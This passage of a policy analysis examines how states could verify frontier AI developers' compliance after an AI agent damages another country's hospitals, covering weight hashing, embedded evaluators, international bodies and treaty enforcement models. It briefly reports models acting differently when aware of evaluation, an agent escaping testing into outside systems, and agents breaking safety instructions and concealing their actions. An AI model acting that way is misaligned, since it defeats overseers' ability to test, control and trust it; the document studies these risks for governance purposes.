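Evaluators have since had better access. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version through an API. An evaluator using an API can send questions and read the answers, but has to take the company's word for which model produced them.

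A cryptographic hash could help reviewers check whether the model in use is identical to the one an evaluator tested. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the weights would give a different code. The evaluator would record the hash when it tested the model, and reviewers would later compare it with the hash of the model in use. The comparison would reveal nothing else useful about the weights.

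The difficult part is proving that the hashed file is the one used to answer customers. Security features inside chips might eventually do this by signing a record of what the chips ran. Baker and colleagues think these features could leave the smallest margin of error of any method, but they raise unsolved technical problems and depend on suppliers that the other side may not trust.

Identical weights can also behave differently once the developer adds instructions, filters and tools. A model that was harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with a browser and permission to run commands, so reviewers should compare the whole system. Testing can also change behaviour. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of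 evaluation or oversight. A matching hash is therefore good evidence that the developer kept its promise, but weaker evidence that the model will behave in B's hospitals as it did in the test.

### Managed access to AI secrets

Much of this evidence would also be valuable to a competitor or a thief. The managed access rules that protect unrelated secrets in a chemical weapons inspection could work like this for AI:

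1. The two sides agree on a narrow question, such as "Did every agent in the June run have a block on connections to health systems?"
2. The developer places the relevant records on computers in a secure room with no outside connection.
3. The reviewers read the records there, or run a program that both sides have already inspected.
4. The reviewers leave with an answer of yes, no or "cannot determine", and a short description of the evidence. The developer can ask them to remove secrets from the description but cannot change the answer.

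Reviewers can query the model without copying it, so the weights never have to leave the developer's control. If reviewers need to know whether the training data included stolen hospital records, a program can search the data and report only whether it found any. Reviewers could also publish a finding that the developer took 60 days to fix a security flaw when the rules allowed 30, without revealing what the flaw was.

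METR has already worked in a similar way with Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For this review, METR read five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on evidence that the public could not see. But Anthropic had chosen to cooperate with a reviewer it knew, and governments in a dispute would trust each other far less.

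The shared data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would help with that. Both sides would check the building, the chips and the software before any confidential material went in. A would want proof that the test program could not leak the weights, and B that it could not simply print "yes". Even honest answers reveal some information, and a long series of answers to yes-or-no questions could reveal a lot about a model's design. The treaty should therefore limit reviewers to questions about the obligation in dispute.

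A might still refuse because its army or intelligence agencies use the same model or data centre, or because it suspects that some inspectors are spies. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political problem for some AI agreements. A might also refuse because it expects an unfavourable finding, and B cannot tell from a refusal which reason is the real one.

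Some questions are also much more intrusive than others. A developer can open the records of one run to show that it followed the rules. To prove that no secret run took place anywhere in the country, A might have to open every large data centre. B would therefore be wise to ask about one model and a few specific dates.

### Embedded evaluators in 2026

Outside experts who already worked inside the developer could answer many of these questions sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access" too. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators can observe models during training, speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Such work is close to a permanent compliance review, but the arrangements so far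 vary widely.

| Evaluator | Developer | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments by six staff inside the company | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Tests of models and their safeguards | Terms still unsettled when Anthropic announced the work |
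| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, by six staff over four months | Needs OpenAI's involvement to talk in substance with staff it has not approved |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
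| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic has gone further, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. These terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict control over this as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve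 the full text of reports.

On 5 November, METR published an analysis of internal Anthropic data received over about 11 weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project had begun earlier and was separate from the embedded programme. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also accepted that Anthropic's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

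OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They will see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, checkpoints and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is more access than most outside testers have had, but less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's work was not due to begin until early December, and neither company's embedded programme appears to have published a report by late November. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

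### Could an affected state rely on them?

B would first have to find out whether the evaluators had checked the developer's compliance with the rules on the day of the hospital incident. As thezvi observes, none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. They may produce excellent research on how models behave, but B could not learn from them whether the developer complied that day.

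The developers also choose the evaluators. OpenAI approves Transluce's individual staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Some evaluators are more financially independent than others. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, and METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to be invited back. Anthropic, by contrast, will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, the kind of tie that a group of evaluators opposed in an open letter.

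Confidentiality rules could prevent B from learning what the evaluators know. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but B has no right to see them.

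Still, B would be wrong to dismiss these evaluators. METR reported that Anthropic was speeding up while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A finding that embarrasses a developer is more credible when the developer had a chance to influence the report. A report that finds no problems deserves less weight, particularly if the evaluators had a narrow task or the developer removed the supporting evidence.

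B could therefore use an unfavourable report to justify requesting a review, but should not accept a favourable report in place of one. A treaty could make embedded evaluators more useful by requiring them to preserve records as soon as an incident came to light. It would also have to release them from their confidentiality agreements when reviewers the developer had not chosen questioned them.

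## Which bodies could carry out a review

If country B cannot rely on evaluators the developer picks, it needs a reviewer that both governments find credible. The reviewer would need a mandate to examine, at B's request, whether a developer or a state had followed the rules. It would also need independence from the origin state, the technical skill to understand the evidence, and access to it.

As of early December 2026, no international body appears to pass all four tests or to have a procedure for outside states to request a review. The EU's AI Office has real powers, but it works for the EU. The table treats the United States as the origin state because American developers ran the agents in the best-known incidents of 2026.

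| Body | Mandate | Independence from the United States | Technical skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety institutes | Shared methods for testing models | Partial, because the US is a member | High | None of its own |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research and tests of models and safeguards | Formally independent, but needs American goodwill | High | Voluntary, often before release |
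| UN scientific panel on AI | Scientific assessment of AI's risks and benefits | Good | High | No right to company records |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Good | Depends on whom governments send | Reports from member governments |
| US-China dialogue | Exchange of views and warnings of incidents | None | Unclear | Whatever each government shares |

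### The network of AI safety institutes

B might first turn to the government bodies that already test advanced models. Their network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

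The new name describes the network's work accurately. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that members had just completed their first joint guidance when they met in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping logs. This would help B indirectly, because A could not easily dismiss a result as the product of an eccentric test if its own institute had endorsed the method. Singapore's institute has also written about testing whole systems instead of models alone, which suits the hospital case because the damage depended on the tools and permissions the model had. But the network has no published role in investigating incidents.

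The network would also struggle to act against one of its members. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. NIST (2026) announced that the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Other governments presumably do the same for their own interests. This does little harm when members discuss how to score a test, but it would matter a great deal if they had to decide whether to investigate an American company. China is not a member, so a review of a Chinese developer would look like an inspection by China's rivals.

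Individual institutes could carry out a review more easily than the network could. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute, and Wählisch (2026) pointed out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the government had not yet settled the institute's mandate or what should happen when its researchers uncover a serious risk. A government in that position could write into the mandate that the institute may examine an incident at another country's request.

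### British tests of American models

Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest to cross-border review in practice. Its staff test American models before release, with access the public does not have. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Several other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect.

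The UK AI Security Institute's access depends entirely on consent, and in September 2026 the origin state interfered when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

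The White House dropped its request after 17 days, following lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 12 October, he announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

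This episode counts against B. Britain is a close ally, its tests were routine, and it had accused no one of wrongdoing. The American government still interrupted the tests, apparently with just a request. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* noted that earlier in the year the same government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. A smaller country investigating an American company after an accident should expect at least as much resistance.

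The institute can find out what a model is able to do, but it has no general mandate to establish whether a developer followed a particular rule on a particular day, as a compliance review would. It is also not fully independent, because it is a directorate of a government department, and ministers want to keep both American goodwill and AI investment. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although The Indian Express described Britain as home to no major AI developer. If a DeepMind model had damaged B's hospitals, Britain might itself be one of the origin states.

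Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to act as an "honest broker" in drawing up global AI standards and plans to make the subject the focus of its 2027 G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute suits that role because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They also note that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and would need legislation to get it. Such a law would have the same limit as the EU's AI Act, because the records would still be in the United States.

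### The United Nations and the Council of Europe

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts come from all regions and assess research for every member state. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, so B could describe its hospital incident there, but the meeting would not investigate it.

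The panel has gone somewhat further. On 21 September it published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, summarised in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The experts concluded that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but they were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing.

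B could cite that brief under the no-harm rule as evidence that informed observers had recognised the danger of an escaped agent. But the panel did not set out to decide whether OpenAI had kept its commitments, and it cannot demand the records needed to do so. No state appears to have a right to order a brief about its own incident.

At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a framework with credible, independent oversight, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). His proposal is so far an invitation to begin talks, and he leaves office at the end of December. Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call, launched on 9 November, commits its signatories to independent assessments and better incident reporting, with non-sensitive results in a public directory. According to Libnanews' *International security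 of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by the Barbados summit, and that Macron argued companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain market access.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from member states, to take effect. It generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, but it covers testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That wording would suit a case in which an agent escapes from a test into a hospital's computer systems better than the AI Act's exemption does.

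The convention has a broad scope but weak institutions. Governments report to a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems, make recommendations and help states settle disputes amicably. The Conference has no inspectors and cannot order anyone to hand over evidence. The United States signed the convention in 2024 but does not appear to have ratified it, and China has not signed. Even once the convention is in force, B could use it only against another party, which probably rules out the United States and China, the countries with the leading developers, for now.

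### The US-China channel

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese text refers to AI (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House did not define what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

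In November, before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would include good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. At the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks. Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

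If the two powers have not yet agreed on how to check each other, they are unlikely to let anyone else check them. B is not part of the dialogue and has no right to use the channel. It could reasonably ask both governments to add a promise to warn any third country whose systems an incident has reached. This would be a small commitment for the two powers and would not require them to accept an inspector.

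### A new inspectorate

Since none of these bodies fits, several researchers have proposed a new one. The comparison of arms control treaties by Andersson Sundén and colleagues also bears on whether states should inspect each other or leave inspections to an institution. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. For example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors for 47.4% of their mechanisms, compared with 4.9% for bilateral ones, which would correspond to 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones.

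The number of parties explains part of the difference. Two states need only one inspection arrangement between them, but the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would need 18,528, one for each pair, which is far too many. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Both reasons favour an institution for B, which could never staff an inspection of a foreign data centre by itself.

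The percentages look more precise than the evidence justifies. The study came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, where about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and students worked with an existing database that ends in 2015. It counts mechanisms, so a treaty with many inspection clauses can affect the results more than one with few. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors. The figures cover what states agreed to and don't measure whether it worked. They support the modest claim that states have often accepted institutional inspectors when many countries were involved.

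Most leading frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so those two governments might prefer to inspect each other and exclude other states. The agency in the draft superintelligence treaty would be formally multilateral, but the same two governments would control it.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new agency modeled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors, rather than extra duties for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Staffing it would be difficult. They estimate that OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, compared with $13 million at $130,000 each. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, which already drives experienced people away.

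Governments could afford $50 million between them, and they might not need to match companies' salaries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain's institute has recruited strong technical staff on lower pay than companies offer. Some people will evidently give up money for interesting work and a chance to reduce the danger. It would be harder to keep inspectors impartial, because an inspector who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to upset it. The agency could impose a waiting period before inspectors join a company they have reviewed, but this would make recruitment even harder.

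Such an agency would take years to create. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, but it did not take effect until 1997. Some scientists have called for a more limited body to begin with. According to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*, 350 scientists from 31 countries signed an open letter calling for an international body to which companies would report cases of AI systems breaking out of containment. The information would be open to the public. Such a registry could not inspect anyone, but B could use it to learn what had happened elsewhere and whether its own case fitted a pattern.

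### Certifying whole countries

An international body could inspect the governments that supervise AI developers, rather than the developers themselves. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes such a body, which would check whether a country's AI rules and enforcement met an agreed standard. It would certify the country as a whole, and the country would remain responsible for its companies.

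Aviation partly works this way. Auditors from ICAO, the UN aviation agency, examine whether a government has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for fixing safety problems, rather than checking every airline. Other countries can impose consequences for a poor result. The United States, which makes its own assessments against ICAO standards, downgraded Mexico's regulator in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add new services to the United States until Washington restored the rating in September 2023.

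Trager and colleagues propose enforcing AI certification through trade restrictions. Participating countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and would stop selling those countries specialised chips. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* develops the idea of restricting chips. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues this would be enforceable because few companies make the necessary parts. Many steps in AI chip production have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control.

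To certify A's regulator, auditors would examine whether A's rules were strong enough, which B could not learn from a review of one developer. Certification would also be less intrusive, because the auditors would mostly need laws, budgets, staff lists and a sample of case files, and would not usually need access to model weights.

But B would not learn what happened in its hospitals from an audit every few years. It would need a rule allowing a serious incident to prompt an early audit, which would also examine how A's regulator had handled that case. The sanctions would also work poorly against the United States, the most important origin state. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so a threat to withhold chips would put little pressure on it. Import bans could hurt American companies, but B would need large economies to join it, and many of their businesses depend on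 American models. In the Mexican case, the larger economy imposed the restriction.

Belfield expected an agency to grow gradually out of the network of safety institutes. Members would first test models together, then agree on safeguards, and later monitor compliance and try out data-centre audits. Two years on, the network has produced testing guidance and dropped "safety" from its name. It may still develop as he hoped, but it has not started moving towards inspections.

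### A panel from a standing roster

States could set up a roster of experts more quickly than they could set up an agency, and they could use the same roster for inquiries into training runs and for reviews after an incident. The UN already has a similar arrangement for chemical and biological attacks. Any member state can report a suspected attack to the Secretary-General, who can send a team to investigate and who keeps a roster of experts and laboratories nominated by governments.

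In Syria, for example, such a mission waited five months for permission to enter the country, then produced a finding three weeks after reaching the site of the Ghouta attack. The government had asked in March 2013 for an investigation of an earlier attack near Aleppo, but negotiations over access kept the team out until 18 August. The Ghouta attack took place three days later. The experts entered the area on 26 August and reported on 16 September that they had clear evidence of sarin. Their mandate did not allow them to decide who was responsible.

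The experts on that mission came from the OPCW and the World Health Organization, which had trained people ready to travel. An AI roster would therefore need more than a list of names. It would need institutions that could release staff at short notice, and the safety institutes are the obvious candidates. Members of the network could then take part in reviews without the network having to agree on each case.

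A roster would ease the pay problem, since an engineer might accept a lower rate for six weeks but not for six years. Conflicts of interest would be harder to manage. Many of the best candidates have worked for a developer, own its shares or need its permission to continue their research. The organisers would have to publish these connections and exclude anyone with a current tie to the developer under review. A permanent agency could train people and avoid some of these ties, but B would have to wait for it to be set up.

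### A request from a country without a frontier developer

Suppose state B has 20 million people, a small AI institute and no frontier developer. An American company's AI agent disables B's hospital scheduling in December 2026, and B wants a review within two months.

B would first ask the company and the American government for information. Trump's AI task force announced in October that developers must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), so the government may already have a report. B can ask for a copy, but the United States does not have to provide one.

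B could then approach Britain. *Great Britain* (The St Kitts Nevis Observer, 2026) reports that Britain and Canada renewed an agreement in October 2026, under which they will share more information and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. B could seek a similar agreement, although Canada benefits from an existing intelligence alliance with Britain that B may lack. British experts could examine B's servers and test the public version of the model without asking the US government. They would need the company's cooperation to test an internal version, and the British government might not want to risk its own access to American models for the sake of B's hospitals.

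B could also ask the UN scientific panel to consider the incident in a future brief. That would probably take too long for a two-month review, and the panel would not have to agree.

Today, B would pay for the review. A team of three experts and four technical staff working for eight weeks would do about 1.1 person-years of work (7 × 8 ÷ 52). Their pay would total about $140,000 at annual salaries of $130,000, or about $540,000 at $500,000. Travel, computing and a secure room would cost extra. A country of 20 million could afford this, so access is a bigger obstacle to one review than money.

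Repeated reviews, or reviews for poorer states, would need shared funding. Under the Espoo Convention, the two states normally split the cost of an inquiry equally, which could discourage a poor country from requesting one. A treaty could instead require large developers to pay an annual fee to the secretariat, which would pay the reviewers so that none of them depended on the company under review for payment.

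If B appointed the experts itself, A would call them partisan. The secretariat could instead propose nine people from a roster, all from outside both countries, and give each government a day to strike out three names. At least three would remain, and neither government could delay the process by refusing to take part. Another option is to follow aviation practice, where the country in which a plane crashes normally leads the investigation and the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can send representatives. On that model, B would lead the review and A could send representatives, which might make the United States more willing to take part.

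If the United States refused to cooperate with a review, no existing body could overrule it. The events of September suggest that a refusal could also stop a willing company from helping. Reviewers would then have to rely on B's server logs, the hospitals' maintenance records, the company's public statements, the released model and any employees willing to talk.

With these they could probably establish whether the agent had caused the failure, but they could not settle the question of compliance without the company's internal records.

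B should still publish the report, with a list of the records the reviewers requested but did not receive. Other governments could use that list to decide what to demand from the same company before letting it sell to their hospitals.

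## How the two models compare

No existing body could overrule a refusal by the United States, so states that want dependable reviews would have to negotiate a new procedure and decide how much it should rely on cooperation and how much on compulsion. Lawyers and political scientists have argued about this choice since the early 1990s, mostly over environmental, trade and arms control treaties. The managerial school thinks that help and dialogue produce most compliance, while the enforcement school thinks that demanding treaties fail without penalties. For frontier AI, which model works better depends mainly on how much a rule requires a developer or its government to give up.

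### The case for consensus

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, set out the managerial argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments usually mean to keep the treaties they sign. They negotiated the terms to suit their interests, their officials follow established rules out of routine, and most of them feel bound by law.
2. A state that breaks a treaty has therefore usually not decided to cheat. The text may be ambiguous, the state may lack the money or skill to comply, or the necessary changes may take years.
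3. Punishment cures none of these problems, and sanctions are costly and hard to organise.
4. A treaty should instead clarify its rules, help members that are struggling and make everyone's conduct visible.

The early years of the Montreal Protocol support this argument. Four years after states signed it, only about half the members had fully reported their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, as it required. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help, so a penalty would not have enabled them to report.

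Chayes and Chayes accept that states sometimes cheat, and argue that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, much as the police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although a 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of the country. The United States complained for years and linked the issue to progress on new arms agreements, but never seriously tried to leave the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. But tolerance can encourage a state to go further. Some observers thought the United States had invited the Krasnoyarsk breach by ignoring earlier radars about 400 kilometres from the border.

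Chayes and Chayes say that the first premise is an assumption. Nobody can count every time states kept or broke their commitments, or decide how many peaceful borders would offset Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They chose the assumption because it directs attention to things that treaty drafters can improve. That reason is sensible for a drafter, but it does not help country B judge whether country A is telling the truth about a particular model.

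### The case for confrontation

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that states mostly comply, but they explain it differently:

1. States choose which treaties to make, and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.
2. A good record may therefore mean only that existing treaties ask for little.
3. The more a treaty asks for, the more a state can gain by cheating while the others comply.
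4. A demanding treaty therefore needs a penalty that costs the cheat at least as much as it gained.

Downs and colleagues compare treaties to a school orchestra that rehearses less than before and still makes few mistakes. This may be because rehearsals are useless or because the orchestra has switched to easier music. They call a treaty's difficulty its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. The SALT II arms treaty was shallow by this standard because it let the superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%, much as they had already planned.

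Downs and colleagues use a simple model of a trade deal to show why depth matters. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A deal to cut them by 5% holds if each country would answer cheating by suspending the deal for two rounds. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. Even if both countries threaten to end the deal for good, the largest cut they can sustain is about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions.

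One historical case is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan had announced. Both countries could afford to comply, and confusion about the text explained only some of the disputes. The United States missed most of Japan's breaches, and domestic politics discouraged it from acting on those it knew about.

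Trade law offers a more encouraging case. Under the old world trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made rulings automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues doubt that the deeper cuts would have been possible without this change. But a powerful state can disable an enforcement system, just as it can disable a friendly committee. The United States blocked appointments to the trade organisation's appeals body, which could no longer hear new cases from December 2019.

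The two schools can read the same evidence in opposite ways. The political scientist Robert Keohane searched two centuries of American foreign policy and found only 40 theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment was inconvenient enough to put compliance in doubt. Chayes and Chayes cite this as a sign that deliberate breaches are rare. Downs and colleagues could reply that governments had avoided making promises they might later regret.

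Downs and colleagues think that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They still recommend enforcement because governments know how to strengthen it, whereas nobody knows how to change another country's ideas on purpose.

### Testing the premises on frontier AI

The managerial school's point about incapacity seems weak for AI, since the leading developers are rich and mostly based in rich countries. But money does not guarantee compliance. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution had clear language and gave its parties enough time, but statistical tests found no sign that states with more political capacity complied better.

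However, AI developers do not yet know how to make agents stay reliably within their limits, and OpenAI did not discover until August 2026 what its agent had done in June. Being unable to control an agent is a good excuse for failing to stop it, but a poor excuse for choosing to run it. A fine would not supply the missing technique, but it could discourage a developer from connecting an agent to the internet before it knows how to control it.

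Governments may have a better excuse, because a treaty binds A but the conduct that matters is the developer's. Chayes and Chayes note that Iraq's secret nuclear programme obtained supplies from firms in the United States and West Germany, whose governments presumably had the greatest will and ability to control such exports. If A's regulator has made an honest effort, a committee could help it hire inspectors and improve its rules, and let penalties fall on the developer.

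Ambiguity is a much stronger explanation, because AI rules are so new. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a prototype that escapes from testing, so a developer could break the rule in good faith. An agreed interpretation would then be more useful than a fine. But a party can exploit unclear rules. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence, while Congress insisted on a strict reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Pentagon created a legal unit that checked each test against classified rules and usually approved it because of design limits that outsiders could not necessarily see. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. A developer that judges itself against its own internal safety rules expects the affected state to accept a very similar kind of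 self-review.

Rivalry makes the enforcement school more persuasive. *Constitutionalising Secondary Rules in Global Environmental Regimes* (Cardesa-Salzmann, 2012) found that compliance procedures modelled on Montreal's seem to work less well where states' main obligations are reciprocal, meaning that each state complies in return for the others' compliance. A limit on training would be this kind of obligation, because China would lose ground if it stopped a large run while the United States secretly continued. Baker and colleagues likewise warn that states may not restrain their own AI development unless they can trust others to do the same.

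Other AI duties are much less demanding. A developer that tells B about a break-in loses some reputation and perhaps a few customers, and OpenAI has said it would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Dialogue and publicity may be enough to get developers to comply with a duty like this. But their compliance would not show that they would also obey an unenforced limit on training.

The enforcement argument also has a problem with frontier AI, because B cannot punish the United States or China. Sanctions work best against weak countries, and usually only strong countries can impose them. B is a small market, so it has little to withhold.

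The regulation of oil tankers suggests a way around this problem. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where almost nobody was watching, and discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Officials could check these in port and detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The new tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space, but owners complied almost perfectly. The managerial school credits the easier monitoring. Downs and colleagues answer that monitoring worked because detention was costly, and the case does not favor either explanation.

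An AI treaty could copy both features. A general duty to keep agents under control resembles the old discharge limit, because a breach may leave no visible trace. A duty to record every connection an agent makes outside the developer's network, in a log that staff cannot alter, would be easier to check. Countries that buy AI services could then turn away any developer without a current certificate, as ports do with ships. This would not affect a lab that sells nothing abroad, but it would let many small markets apply the same test at the same time.

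### The record side by side

| | Consensus-based review | Confrontational review |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to join | High, especially where the treaty offers help | Higher than often assumed: the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members |
| Frequency of use | Regular where states file reports: about 20 countries were on the Montreal committee's July 2026 agenda | Rare: no known challenge inspection since 1997 |
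| Speed | Years in contested cases such as Bystroe and Astravets | Days on paper for an inspection; more than three years for the MH17 decision |
| Access | Mostly what the accused state chooses to supply | A right of entry on paper, which North Korea refused |
| Quality of facts | Good when outside figures or measurements exist; poor against a government that lies | Potentially the best, but neither biological weapons meeting reached a conclusion |
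| Risk of abuse | Stalling by the accused state | Spying, harassment and propaganda by the accuser |
| Effect on conduct | Better laws in Ukraine, but both construction projects went ahead | A freeze of about eight years in North Korea's plutonium programme, then collapse |

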